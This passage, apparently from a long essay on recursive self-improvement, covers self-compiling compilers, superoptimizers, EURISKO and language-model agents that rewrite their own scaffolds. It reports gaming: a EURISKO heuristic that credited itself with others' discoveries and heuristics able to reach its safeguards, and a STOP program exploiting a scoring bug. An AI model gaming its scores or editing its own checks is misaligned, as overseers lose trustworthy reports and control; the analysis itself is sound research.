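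The newer superoptimizer got further because it searches forwards from the input and backwards from the desired result until the two searches meet. With 100 choices per instruction, there are 100 million possible four-instruction programs, but only 10,000 possible first halves and 10,000 possible second halves. A programmer had to think of this method and write it into the source, since a faster copy of the old superoptimizer would still have searched in only one direction.

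### Random search and language models

STOKE, the superoptimizer that Schkufza and colleagues built, runs until it reaches a time limit. It makes random changes to a program, keeps every change that improves it, and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse to avoid getting stuck. Each of its two phases is limited to 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 machines. This let it search among nearly 400 kinds of instruction, and it found a version of a multiplication routine from the encryption library OpenSSL that ran 1.6 times as fast as the one GCC produced.

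An early version of STOKE often matched GCC but rarely matched code written by experts. It changed programs in small steps, and no series of small improvements led from GCC's code to the expert code. A random search would get there eventually, but Schkufza and colleagues considered the chance of success in a reasonable time too low to be useful. They solved the problem by adding a phase that starts from random instructions and looks for any correct program, regardless of speed. The other phase then makes the results faster. Running the early version modestly faster would have done little to help it find the expert code.

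Real search curves also tend to have jumps. The largest speedup over GCC that Phothilimthana and colleagues report, a factor of 17.8, took two seconds to find, while a speedup of 1.81 took 19 minutes. Between jumps the curve is flat, so k is zero. If a faster copy doesn't reach the next jump within its time limit, it produces the same code as its predecessor and the loop ends.

Language models can avoid much of the blind search because they propose plausible programs. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, trained a model to rewrite the machine instructions that GCC had produced for short contest programs. On average, the results ran 1.46 times as fast as GCC's with one attempt and 1.93 times as fast with the best of eight. If the speedup grows logarithmically between those points, it fits the curve 1.46 + 0.23 · ln(v), where v is the number of attempts. A loop with that curve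 would settle at about 1.56 times the original speed, with the first round adding 0.46 and all later rounds together about 0.10.

This estimate is generous because it assumes the model would speed up its own operation as much as it speeds up a contest program. The model also can't replace the compiler. When Wei and colleagues gave it the C source without GCC's output, none of its code compiled.

In *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation*, Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with Clang and obtained programs that ran 1.25 times as fast on average as with Clang alone. Half of the programs gained at most 10%, but one ran 1,384 times as fast after the system had, among other things, simplified the program's search for a path through a grid. They explain that most programs contain few opportunities that compilers miss, though a larger search budget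 improved their results. For self-compilation, however, only the gain on the compiler's own source matters, and developers have usually tuned that source for years.

Much of the work in 2026 concerns kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on graphics processors. Several results show returns diminishing quickly. In *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026), a second attempt raised the share of correct kernels by 24 percentage points, while going from four attempts to eight raised it by only 3. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that more attempts don't reliably produce faster kernels unless the model gets useful new feedback. On ordinary processors, the models in *HPC-Bench* (2026), given three attempts at each program, found a correct version at least as fast as the original about 70% of the time, but one at least 1.5 times as fast only 10 to 17% of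 the time.

Other results are more favourable to long searches. *KernelFoundry* (2026) describes a search that was still finding faster kernels after 80 rounds. The kernels in *CompoundingKernel* (2026) ran 5.3 times as fast on average as the official versions they started from. But a large total gain doesn't imply a large k, which depends on how much more the search would have found if it had run somewhat faster. According to *Kernel Forge* (2026), the largest search budgets raised costs sharply and improved individual kernels, but didn't necessarily shorten the total running time, because most of that time was spent in kernels that already had strong versions.

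None of these experiments measures k for a compiler, because none of the systems compiles itself. They suggest that k is usually well below 1 and often close to zero, with occasional jumps when a search finds something new.

Compiler developers can also use superoptimizers without giving up the fixed point. Massalin suggested running the slow search in advance and adding the sequences it finds to an ordinary optimizer's list of replacements. Cox mentions that two developers used a superoptimizer this way to remove branches from GCC's output. The compiler applies the results as fixed rules, so its output depends only on the source.

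### Why even a k above 1 cannot last

The speed v compares how long two binaries take to do the same job, such as translating a given program and trying a given number of variations. Every binary has to read its input and write its output, which takes some minimum time on a given processor, however good the binary's machine code is.

Suppose b1 takes 100 seconds for the job, and reading and writing take at least one second. Then no binary can have a speed above 100. With k = 1.1 the formula gives 98 after 24 rounds and 109 after 25, so the curve must flatten by the 25th round. In practice it would flatten much earlier, since a compiler also has to look up names, check types and choose instructions. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky says self-optimizing compilers stall because their output is flat or bounded.

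A faster processor would raise the limit, but recompiling doesn't change the processor. Some kernel optimizers take this limit into account. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a system that moves on to the next kernel after two hours, after five failed changes in a row, or once it has doubled the kernel's speed. It also moves on when the kernel reaches 90% of the processor's peak performance, because the kernel could then run at most about 11% faster.

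### Functions that have no fastest program

Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, published in 1967, seems to leave room for endless improvement. According to the theorem, some functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, another computes it faster on all but a finite number of inputs. The improvement can be as large as one likes. For some functions, for example, every program can be replaced by one that needs only the square root of its running time, such as a thousand steps instead of a million.

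Blum's theorem doesn't remove the minimum time for a compiler that keeps compiling itself, because such a compiler has only one input, its own source. A program takes a whole number of steps on any input, so that number can't keep falling forever. Each faster program in the theorem may have a few inputs on which it isn't faster, and the compiler's source could be one of them.

A practical compiler couldn't improve in this way on ever larger programs either. Suppose a function had the square-root property and every program for it had to read all n characters of its input, which takes at least n steps. For any such program, there is a faster one that takes the square root of its time. The faster program also needs at least n steps, so the original needs at least n². This new bound applies to every program for the function, including the faster one, so the original needs at least n⁴, and so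 on. On large enough inputs, computing such a function takes longer than any fixed power of n. A compiler whose running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the source can't be computing a function like that.

Hutter (2002) points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that no program can compute Blum's sequence of ever faster programs, and that the programs in the sequence keep getting longer.

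Hutter avoids the theorem by considering only programs that provably compute the right function within a provable time limit. He constructs an algorithm that simultaneously searches all possible proofs for qualifying programs, works out how long each would take on the given input, and runs the one that looks fastest so far, which gets 80% of the algorithm's time. On large inputs, the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest qualifying program, if that program's time limit is quick to calculate. Provable improvements of this kind could therefore speed it up at most about fivefold.

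The algorithm is still useless in practice, because it first has to find the proof. For a proof 1,000 bits long, Hutter's bound on the delay is more than 2^1000 steps, a number with over 300 digits. Doubling the search's speed would let it reach proofs about one bit longer in the same time.

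## What the compiler shows about self-improvement loops that stall

In 2008, Yudkowsky used the optimizing compiler as an example of a program that couldn't improve itself in a runaway cascade. The fixed-point proof supports his claim for a compiler that keeps translating the same source. But most programs that change themselves aren't compilers, so the example applies to them only if they stall for the same reason.

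### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning has five steps:

1. A compiler must preserve what a program computes.
2. A compiler's skill at optimizing is part of what it computes.
3. Therefore, compiling itself cannot raise its skill.
4. Speed alone does not raise its skill either.
5. Therefore, the loop ends after one gain.

"Skill" here means the quality of a compiler's output, or how much it improves a given source. By definition, a compiler preserves what a program computes. A compiler is itself a program, and it computes a binary for each source. A more skilful compiler would turn the same source into a different, faster binary, so it would compute something different. A compiler therefore can't become more skilful by compiling itself.

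The fourth step isn't true of every program. If a chess program always looks exactly six moves ahead, a better compiler only makes it choose the same moves sooner. If it has one minute per move instead, the faster copy looks further ahead and plays better, even though the compiler has preserved every rule it follows. Ordinary compilers are like the first program, but the optimizer that searches until its time runs out is like the second and can gain more than once, though k is usually well below 1.

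The last step also assumes that every round starts again from the original source. In the survey *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) suggests that an optimizer applied to itself might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. These figures are illustrative, not measured. For a compiler that retranslates its source, the second gain would be exactly zero. But an optimizer that produces improved source code can work on its own output, and a second pass may find improvements that the first one exposed. Such a loop can last for several rounds, but the optimizer doesn't get better at optimizing, because each version can make the same improvements as the one before.

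### From compilers to other loops

Yudkowsky argued more broadly that a compiler's improvements to itself "do not improve its ability to improve itself". The general claim is that a loop compounds only if each improvement raises the ability to make further ones by enough that k, in the earlier notation, is at least 1.

Yampolskiy makes the same distinction between software that gets better and software that gets better at getting better. He also describes the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that a system able to build a slightly more capable successor leads, after enough generations, to a vastly more capable one. The argument assumes that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. The compiler does not meet this condition, because a faster copy is no better at designing compilers.

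A self-improvement loop can keep producing gains even if they don't compound. Programmers who find ten improvements a year, with no help from the earlier ones, will have found a hundred after ten years. The gains stop only if earlier gains are the only source of later ones. This is the case for a compiler when nobody edits its source, but a team of developers can keep adding improvements.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that profile-guided optimization feeds data from real runs back into the optimizer. A profile does add information that the source lacks, which gives the compiler another speedup. But the compiler's rules for using a profile stay the same, so it doesn't get better at optimizing, and a second profile adds little. The reader also thought the speedups were too modest to start a cascade.

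### Where to draw the boundary of the loop

Tim Tyler, a programmer who took part in the same debate, thought it was a mistake to look at the compiler alone. Computers help people build better computers, editors help them write better editors, and computers and editors also help improve each other. In his view, people and machines together build the next generation of both, and this process has been speeding up for a very long time. He pointed to refactoring tools, which reorganize source code without changing what it does. He had worked on such tools and seen them improve through thousands of tiny steps, with no sudden jump.

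Another reader answered that editors help only a little in building better editors, because the main requirement is better concepts, and a moderately good editor is enough for writing those down. A further reply was that machines weren't writing the code for any of Tyler's tiny steps, and that the process would look different if they wrote it faster than people. The first point is less true now that a language model has written new inlining rules for LLVM.

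The compiler's fixed point applies to a loop that contains only the compiler. Tyler's loop also contains programmers, who can change the source, so the fixed point doesn't refute him. Whether the larger loop compounds depends on how much of the work each tool speeds up. A faster compiler on its own probably speeds up its developers' work only slightly, but other tools may have a greater effect, and their effects may add up, so Tyler's loop could still compound.

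The economist Robin Hanson asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as "recursive", since many important innovations have opened up new things for people to change deliberately, and each of these can help everything else grow. He also noted that such innovations have very rarely changed the overall rate of growth.

The essay Hanson was commenting on had already discussed a similar case. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had imagined a team that would build tools for building better tools, and Hanson had earlier asked why Engelbart didn't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied in the essay that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage on various problems, including some to do with computers. But people still had to do most of the work, the mouse didn't design better mice, and others could copy much of what Engelbart learned, so k was below 1.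 Yudkowsky added that the outcome might have been very different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

A made-up example shows how a useful tool can have a small k. Suppose a year's work on tools normally makes tool builders 10% more productive. The next year, they do 1.1 years' worth of work. The extra tenth of a year's work makes them another 1% more productive, which is a tenth of the first gain, so k is 0.1. All the later rounds would add only about 1.1 percentage points to the first 10%.

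Hanson thought 10% was far too low an estimate of a modern office worker's advantage over one in 1950, especially at making computer tools. Yudkowsky said he had meant the figure to be generous, and that he cared only about improvement that people could reinvest in making better tools. Neither offered a measurement. By Yudkowsky's standard, "recursive" is a matter of degree, since even a computer mouse helps a little in making the next one. Hanson is therefore right that there is no sharp line between changing a mind and changing its tools, though the two could still differ greatly in how much they contribute to further improvement.

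### EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own rules

A compiler isn't allowed to change its own skill, so one might expect a program with that freedom to do better. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University designed such a program, EURISKO, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It explored a subject with heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often been useful, try to generalize it". It stored heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so heuristics could also change one another.

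*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes a heuristic that takes any operation on two things of the same kind and tries giving it the same thing twice. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Lenat also applied it to compiling, which gives a compiler that compiles itself and probably becomes faster.

*EURISKO*, a companion paper by Lenat, describes the program as three nested loops. The program chose a topic, then a promising task within it, and then a heuristic that might help with the task. Each idea and heuristic had a worth score from 0 to 1,000, which could change with its results.

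EURISKO could learn from its attempts to improve its own rules in a way that a compiler cannot learn from its own optimizations. It once loosened a heuristic by replacing AND with OR in the quick test of whether it might apply. The new version passed this test much more often but was useful no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and made several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in such tests. It tried these out cautiously and eventually kept that rule permanently.

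EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a space war game whose players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules filled more than a hundred pages, and Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to represent them. EURISKO then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and used the differences between winners and losers to create new design rules. It began with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships and ended with 96 smaller ones, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons.

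This fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organizers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Some of its general heuristics still worked under the new rules, such as one that favoured nearly extreme designs.

Much of EURISKO's success came from loopholes. Under one rule, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat didn't mind, because his aim was to win the tournament, but he thought little of this would be useful for real navies.

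Lenat also took part in the loop. During the 1,300 hours of computing for Traveller, he stepped in about every 12 hours to remove heuristics he considered bad and reward ones he liked. He credited the 1981 win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and said that neither could have won alone. The wins therefore don't show how far EURISKO could have gone by itself.

### How EURISKO ran out of steam

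EURISKO's freedom to change itself also caused trouble. Lenat had stored the code for its three main loops where the program could modify it, but every such change led to bugs. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that it just added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could reach all of the program's code, including any safeguards, so he finally had to put a small part of it out of their reach.

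In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. Two hundred were interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics, but it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. In the Traveller work, its list of things to try eventually became so short that the program merged it back into its general list for games. Lenat was still optimistic in 1983 and planned to concentrate on circuit design, where EURISKO had also found useful devices. Yudkowsky later judged that its self-improvements hadn't led to enough further improvements, and that Lenat couldn't push it any further.

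Lenat's first explanation came from an earlier program, AM, which had rediscovered parts of elementary mathematics. AM made small changes to short LISP programs, and because LISP fits mathematics so well, the results often defined other useful concepts. As AM built on its discoveries, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes became much less likely to produce anything useful. Heuristics were even harder to improve this way, because some contained more than a page of code.

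He solved part of this problem by dividing each heuristic into many small fields, each with its own purpose. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and the old kinds of change began to work again. EURISKO could also propose new kinds of field, and did so about once for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, stress how much discovery depends on how a program represents ideas. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, agrees that a representation's form must closely match its meaning, and notes that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to make possible never appeared.

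By the end of the decade, Lenat thought that EURISKO mainly lacked knowledge. *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) argues that those who know more learn faster, because people usually learn things close to what they already know. EURISKO knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old does. Lenat's answer was Cyc, a huge collection of everyday knowledge that people entered by hand. He expected it to be learning mostly on its own by about 1994.

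Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked "insight", meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. EURISKO changed its rules blindly or by simple procedures, so it couldn't quickly search an enormous space of possible rules. Tyler objected that Yudkowsky treated insight as something a machine either has or lacks, whereas machines gain understanding of code in many small pieces.

These explanations are compatible, since a program with more knowledge and a better way to represent it would waste fewer attempts. The representation explanation has the best evidence, because Lenat changed the representation and saw more useful heuristics as a result. "Insight" is harder to test unless somebody can measure it separately from success.

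For decades, nobody outside could check any of this. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) said that Lenat had never released the source code and that nobody had reproduced his results. It raised the possibility that EURISKO was another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people. In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, the code turned up in a public archive of old Stanford files, where it had been behind a password all along. White_Flame describes the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* and says that another user later got EURISKO running "with almost no changes". That user, seveno4, published the code in *EURISKO* with instructions for running it on a modern computer.

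Neither page reports that anyone has reproduced the Traveller work or the stall, and no published study appears to have used the recovered code to test Lenat's results. The code shows that the program existed and can still run. Someone could now leave EURISKO running without removing its bad heuristics and count how many useful new ones it produces over time.

The evidence so far suggests that a system's ability to change its own method isn't enough to make its improvements compound. EURISKO could revise the rules it used to revise its rules, but most possible changes were useless or harmful, and finding a good one didn't make the next much easier to find.

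### Can a closed loop learn anything new?

A different argument is that a program working entirely by itself can gain almost nothing, whatever it is free to change. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), Matt Mahoney, a participant in an online discussion of self-improving programs, asked for a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI) without outside help. Its agents would receive no instructions on how to improve, and no outside test would select the best ones.

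Yampolskiy describes the proof that Mahoney later gave. Suppose a program P1 writes an improved program P2, which writes P3, and so on, with nothing coming in from outside. Anyone who wants to describe the nth program doesn't have to write it all out. It's enough to give P1, the number n, and an instruction to run each program in turn until the nth one appears. Write K(p) for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces p, which mathematicians call the Kolmogorov complexity of p. Then

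K(Pn) ≤ K(P1) + K(n) + c,

where c is the fixed length of the instruction. K(P1) is fixed too, so only the description of n can grow. Writing n takes about log₂ n bits, apart from a smaller correction, so a million rounds add about 20 bits and a billion about 30. That is roughly as much as four typed letters. Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The bound is even stricter for a self-compiling compiler. All the binaries from b2 on are identical, so the source s and a way to run it are enough to describe any of them, regardless of the number of rounds.

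The proof is correct, but it limits the length of a description, not what a program can do. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on this kind of objection, warns that the word "complexity" suggests a huge machine full of gears, while the mathematical term means only the length of the shortest program. For example, a program that plays chess perfectly could be very short because it would need little more than the rules. It would try every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of every possible game, then choose the move with the best guaranteed result. However, it couldn't finish choosing its first move in any realistic time.

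Yampolskiy also argues informally that a program can't build a more intelligent one, because the old program could already solve anything the new one could by building it. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* responds to a similar argument by saying that the old program might need far longer. With unlimited time, it could simulate any successor it was able to build. In practice, the successor may be much faster, which would make it worth building.

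AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, is a practical counterexample. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone by playing against itself. Its neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search used these suggestions to look ahead and usually found better moves than the network's first choices. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network guided a better search, which provided better moves to learn from.

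AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, after a few hours of training on thousands of specialized processors. Yet its network was hardly more complex, in Mahoney's sense, than the training program that produced it. If the random choices in training come from a fixed formula, anyone can reproduce the network from the training program, the rules and the number of steps. Everything it learned about good chess already followed from the rules. The training used enormous computation to turn those rules into something that could choose a good move within seconds.

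EURISKO could change its own method, but it stalled. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player using a learning method that people designed and the program never changed. A program can therefore improve enormously without being able to rewrite its own method. AlphaZero's gains do have a limit, because nothing can play better than perfectly. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, for which researchers have worked out perfect play.

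A lack of outside information matters more when a program's own rules don't contain the answer. Lenat considers a program that runs experiments in a simulator of Newtonian physics. It might rediscover Newton's laws or express them in a new form, but it could never discover relativity, because nothing in the simulator obeys relativity. The rules of chess fully define the game, so AlphaZero could generate all the experience it needed.

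### Four causes of stalling

A self-improvement loop can stall for at least four different reasons.

| Cause | Why the gains stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | The program may not change the skill that produces the gains | A compiler that compiles itself |
| Weak feedback | Each gain helps too little in finding the next | EURISKO |
| Ceiling | Nothing better is possible | A program that plays checkers perfectly |
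| No new information | What remains to be learned doesn't follow from what the program has | A physics program with only a Newtonian simulator |

Weak feedback is often a measurement problem. Yampolskiy points out that it can be hard to decide whether a change is an improvement, for instance if one version is better at chess and the other at poker. EURISKO had a simpler form of this problem when it gave a high score to a heuristic whose only effect was to get itself credited for other discoveries. A loop that rewards the wrong changes can make many of them without getting any better at improving itself.

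The ordinary self-compiling compiler stalls at b2 because its task is fixed, and that alone is enough to stop it. It has to preserve its optimization rules when it compiles itself, so getting faster can't improve those rules at all.

A compiler's speed also has a limit, but compilers usually stall well before they reach it. For example, LLVM's developers reduced compile time by changing InstCombine, and that saving was already possible before they made the change.

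The compiler also gets no new information unless somebody supplies a profile or edits the source. This limits how well it can adapt to the way people use it, but the sequence stops at b2 for a different reason. An optimizer with a time limit may find better machine code for the same source by searching further, just as AlphaZero found better moves without new rules. When the time limit makes the quality of the optimizer's output depend on its speed, the usual obstacle is weak feedback, and even with k above 1, improvement would eventually reach the ceiling.

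## Programs that use language models to rewrite themselves

Unlike a compiler that compiles itself, a program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code can change how well it does its job. Such a program usually has two parts, a language model and a scaffold. The model's abilities come from training, which sets billions of numbers called weights, and these normally stay the same while people use the model. The scaffold is ordinary code that selects the model's input, runs the commands it outputs and checks the results. A model with a scaffold for programming is called a coding agent, and it can edit its own scaffold because the scaffold is source code.

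Using a language model to make a program rewrite itself resembles improving a compiler's source between builds, except that the program makes the changes instead of a programmer. Most published systems change the scaffold, which is the code that calls the model, and leave the model's weights unchanged.

### An agent rebuilt from its own description

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, copied the steps of a compiler bootstrap most closely. A language model first wrote a specification for a coding agent: 926 words of English about its commands, its constraints and the loop in which it receives a task, uses tools and reads the results. Monperrus gave this text to Claude Code, an existing agent from Anthropic, and asked it to implement the specification in a single Python file. The new program then received the same text and the same request, and wrote a second program. With s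 for the specification and F(s, a) for the program that agent a writes from it, the steps were

a0 = F(s, Claude Code), a1 = F(s, a0).

Claude Code corresponds to the older compiler b0, a0 to b1, and a1 to b2. Monperrus checked a0 and a1 by hand and found that both met the specification. *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, a blog version of the article, states that the sequence "converges immediately" if agents that pass the same tests against the specification count as equivalent.

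By that definition a0 is already a fixed point, but a much looser one than a compiler's. A compiler's source determines exactly which binary the compiler makes from each program, whereas the 926-word English specification leaves many choices open. Two agents could both meet it and still word their error messages differently or solve the same task in different ways. A language model's output is also usually partly random, so the same agent may write a different file the next time. The proof for compilers doesn't apply here because it requires both an exact meaning and deterministic output.

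A weaker argument still holds. If every agent that meets the specification writes another one that does, all later generations will meet it too. But the specification describes only the scaffold, and whether an agent can write its successor depends largely on the model it calls. Monperrus reports that the bootstrap worked only with recent leading models, and that earlier or smaller ones wrote faulty programs.

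The experiment ended after one self-built generation and didn't measure how well either agent writes code, so it doesn't show how performance changes over successive rounds. There is little reason to expect a1 to be better than a0, since both follow the same specification. Monperrus concludes that improving the agent means improving the specification, much as compiler developers have to improve the source.

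The looser fixed point also makes it harder to find hidden behavior carried over from earlier versions. Wheeler's test for compilers relies on two untampered builds matching bit for bit, which two untampered agents would almost never do. Monperrus suggests having two independent engineers or models implement the specification and comparing how the results behave. This can expose ambiguities in the specification, but it would miss a back door that stays inactive during the comparison.

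### An improver applied to itself

Monperrus asked for the same agent again. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had earlier asked a program for a better version of itself. Their "improver" takes a program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Write L for the language model and u for a score that rates an improver by how good the programs it produces are. The rounds are then

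I1 = I0(u, I0, L), I2 = I1(u, I1, L), and so on.

The improver receives its own source as the program to improve. The language model L stays fixed, but the improver can change its own behaviour, and each round starts from the previous round's result instead of the original source.

Zelikman and colleagues scored improvers on a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A secret subset of the bits determines each string's label, some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score rose over one to three rounds. An improver from a four-round run also beat the original on five other tasks. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a task that involves satisfying many logical conditions at once, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on another.

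With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%, although that model had started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65% against 61%. Some of GPT-3.5's ideas, such as replacing random pieces of text, did little harm to a short program but damaged the longer improver. In other runs, the loop selected an improver that returned whatever it was given. This improver is also a fixed point, because it returns its own source unchanged, whether the score has risen or fallen.

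A mistake in the scoring code also gave one program an accuracy of more than 1,000% when it returned its answers in an unexpected arrangement. One of EURISKO's heuristics had exploited the same kind of weakness by crediting itself with other discoveries. The first few rounds with GPT-4 helped, but the experiment doesn't show when the gains would have ended, because Zelikman and colleagues chose the number of rounds in advance.

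### Eighty rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach for practical agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests and kept an archive of earlier agents. Each round had four steps:

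1. The system picked a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A separate language model read the record of a task the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent made this change to a copy of its own scaffold.
4. The system tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

The first agent could only run commands and view or replace whole files. Later ones could also view selected lines, replace short passages, and make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. The score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, had risen from 14% to 38%.

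Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

The third row is the most useful comparison with a compiler. The agents improved but the program that improved them did not, and this setup still achieved 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. The other 11 seem to come from letting improved agents make the next changes. A second measurement supports this, since 51% of the agents that the full system produced could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every change.

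These figures allow a rough estimate of k. In the earlier formula, feedback turns a first gain g into a total gain of g/(1 − k). If g is 19 points and the total is 30, k is about 0.37. The Polyglot figures, 14 and 24 points, give about 0.42. Both estimates are rough because they assume that every percentage point represents the same amount of skill and that the runs had reached their limit. Still, they are consistent with k above 0 but well below 1.

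Part of the gain also depended on the tasks and model used in the run. The 38% on Polyglot comes from 50 tasks that the system had used to choose among agents. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller. The SWE-bench scaffold raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%, but the Polyglot scaffold raised the same model's score by barely a point.

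The best score hadn't clearly levelled off when the run ended. Progress came in jumps, and two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. The second of these drops came in round 56, and the system still found a new best agent afterward. By contrast, when the starting agent made every change, the gains tapered off quickly. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

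### Getting better at improving

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a higher test score is also better at improving its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent's score predicts the best result among its descendants. The correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. Some strong agents had worse descendants than some mediocre ones.

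Their own system therefore scores an agent by the combined success of its descendants, a measure that predicted later results much better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. Starting from 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the system reached 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference is two tasks, but the system used less than half the computing time. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. That run stopped after its allotted 8,000 tests, so it doesn't show that the agents had stopped improving either.

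*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can also change how they decide what to improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the procedure that reads the test results and makes that decision, and no agent could change it. A hyperagent contains one part that does the task and another that proposes changes to both parts.

In the most direct test of whether the improving part had improved, Zhang and colleagues moved it to a new subject. They first ran hyperagents for 100 rounds on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze the improving part and had the hyperagents spend 50 rounds improving programs that grade mathematical proofs.

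| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the part that does the task | 0.10 |
| Only the part that makes improvements | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

EURISKO stalled, which left it unclear whether a program could learn much about improving programs. Here the learned improver clearly worked better than the original on a subject it hadn't practised. Among other things, the hyperagents had begun to record which changes helped and write notes for later rounds. The zero in the first row exaggerates the contrast. The original task program scored nothing because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing that.

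The advantage shrank in a longer run. When the improving part could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.64 and those without it 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience seems to have made the gains come sooner without raising the final score much. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The model, the tasks and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

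### Scores that have to flatten

No test score can rise above 100%, so every one of these curves would have to flatten even if the agents kept getting better at improving themselves. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a short proof. Suppose the score starts at V and rises by g1 in the first round, g2 in the second and so on. Since it can't exceed 1,

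g1 + g2 + g3 + … ≤ 1 − V,

and the gains must shrink towards zero.

Some recent systems score close to the maximum on their tests. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent can compare its failures on several tasks, or its own attempt with that of an agent from another lineage. The system raised a fairly small model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by rewriting only the scaffold, which left at most 6.7 points to gain. The same scaffold with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9%.

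ELITE, a system from November 2026, does not use task scores during the loop. In each round, the agent writes several separate changes to the same parent, compares the code and combines the changes that fit together. The loop checks only that the result is a working agent. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, report that ELITE went from 60% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The Darwin machine reached 86.7% but took about nine times as long, and the Huxley machine reached 88.3% in about three times as long. One task is worth 1.7 points, so the three methods, though different, ended within about two tasks of each other. This would be expected if the fixed model and the benchmark limited the scores, but 60 tasks are too few to settle it.

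Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues distinguish between a limit on the score and a limit on what an agent can reach. In their example, an agent writes a script that runs one test in isolation and reuses it in later rounds, so it can check changes it couldn't check before, even though its model is the same. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-agent, which alters its own tools while working on a problem. A fixed model may therefore guarantee an eventual ceiling without guaranteeing that gains shrink steadily before then. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also assume the ceiling and prove only what follows from it.

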